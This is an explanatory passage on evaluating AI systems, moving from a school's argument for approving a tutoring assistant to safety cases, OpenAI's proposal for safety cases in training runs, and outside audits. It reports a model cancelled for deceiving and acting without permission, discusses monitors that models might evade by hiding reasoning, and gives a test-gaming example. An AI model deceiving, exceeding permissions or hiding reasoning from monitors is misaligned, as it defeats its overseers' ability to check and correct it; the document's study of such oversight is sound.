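- **Scoring** goes from the assistant's replies to marks. It assumes that the grader marks correctly.
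- **Generalisation** goes from the marks on a hundred conversations to how the assistant would do on all conversations of that kind. It assumes that the hundred are a fair sample.
- **Extrapolation** goes from those conversations to homework with real students. It assumes that the two are alike in the ways that matter.
- **Decision** goes from expected performance to approving the assistant. It assumes that performance at this level does more good than harm.

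More evidence for one step does not make up for a gap in another. If the school tests a thousand conversations instead of a hundred, it can generalise more safely, but it still does not know whether real students will behave like those in the test.

A claim about these hundred conversations alone needs only the scoring step, while the decision to approve the assistant needs all four.

### The case for the tutoring assistant

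The school can now replace "the assistant passed, so it is good enough" with the more exact claim that this version of the assistant is good enough for its thirteen-year-olds to use for algebra homework this year. It then has to support each of the five premises behind a full pass. For each premise, the table also gives a possible *defeater*, a discovery that would undermine the premise.

| Premise | Evidence | Possible defeater |
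|---|---|---|
| The list omits nothing the purpose requires | Teachers draw up their own lists, and students take a later test without help | Students who used the assistant do worse alone |
| The purpose requires each item | Teachers rate the items, and the school compares learning with and without each behaviour | Students learn just as well when the assistant confirms a correct final answer |
| Each test measures its item | The battery catches planted faults, and scores hold up on new conversations | An assistant that always points to the last line passes |
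| The pass rule combines the results correctly | The school repeats the battery and counts replies with no fault at all | Every item passes, but most replies contain some fault |
| The results hold in the conditions of use | Students try the assistant on real homework, and the school retests it after updates | The assistant gives in when a student demands the answer |

A defeater does not always mean that the school should reject the assistant. If students learn just as well when the assistant confirms a finished answer, the school should rewrite the fourth item, and might then approve an assistant it had previously failed. If students do worse alone, approving the assistant would defeat the school's purpose, even if it scored well.

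For the pass rule, the school could borrow a method from *AusClinBench*, which set a threshold of 90% and specified in advance how to treat borderline results. The leading model would pass if the whole confidence interval around its score was above 90%, and fail if the whole interval was below. If the interval included 90%, *AusClinBench* called for more questions before a decision. An assistant with 92 good replies out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 85% to 96%, so the school would need more conversations.

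An argument with five premises can be weak even when each premise is probably true. If the school is 90% sure of each one and the possible errors are independent, it should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. In the worst case, where no two premises could be false together, the figure falls to 50%. These percentages would be guesses in practice, but they show why the school should spend its next week on the premise it trusts least. At present that is probably the first, because none of the six items mentions withdrawing help.

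### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries have for years used a similar kind of argument, called a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers usually start with a top-level claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each.

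A safety case differs from the school's argument so far mainly by starting with what could go wrong. The assistant might reveal one student's records to another, or respond badly to a child who says she is being hurt at home. The school's six items cover neither risk, and an assistant could tutor algebra very well and still be unsafe for children to use.

A safety case must also cover the whole system that people will use. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to handle the resulting errors. Aviation auditors therefore expect evidence from the level at which a fault could occur, so checking for faults in how parts work together requires testing those parts together.

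AI evaluators do this much less often. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. The school's full system includes the vendor's hidden instructions, the homework website, and the teacher who is supposed to notice problems.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

Developers now discuss safety cases for training as well as for release, because an AI agent can do damage while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to complete structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI writes that these documents would ideally amount to safety cases, but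 it calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Bu's Chinese news report on the proposal, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

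The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a company's internal use of a model or its public release, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A complete case for training would therefore not show whether the finished model is safe to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release.

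### When a safety case becomes a form

A safety case can turn into another checklist. Its writers know which headings the reviewers expect and can fill in each one without asking whether the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

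In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aspire to, but writes, "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern." He doubts that doing everything on the list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list of safeguards still needs an argument that together they are enough, because a very capable system might get around all of them in a way nobody had listed.

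Some of OpenAI's guidelines could make the process harder to fake. Bu reports that a colleague must write a dissent, looking for holes in the case and assessing the risk separately, and that the training team must reply. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument, and a newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

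These rules help most if people use them to say no. A dissenter whose career depends on the project may write a mild dissent, and all the veto-holders Bu names work for the company. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived and acted without permission more than its predecessor. That shows the company will sometimes hold back a model, but it is not evidence that the new process for training works, because the decision was about a release.

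Outsiders can test a case more independently. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to examine four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
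- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could each turn out to be false, which makes them more useful than a heading such as "monitoring". The last claim also affects how far the others can be relied on, because if models could hide their reasoning, finding no attempts at subversion would be much weaker evidence that there had been none.

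Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

A company can also check its reviewers by giving them a draft safety case with a planted fault and seeing whether they object. The draft could cite a test of the wrong model version, or leave out a known way to escape containment. If the reviewers approve it, the company will know that they are completing the paperwork without scrutinizing the case.
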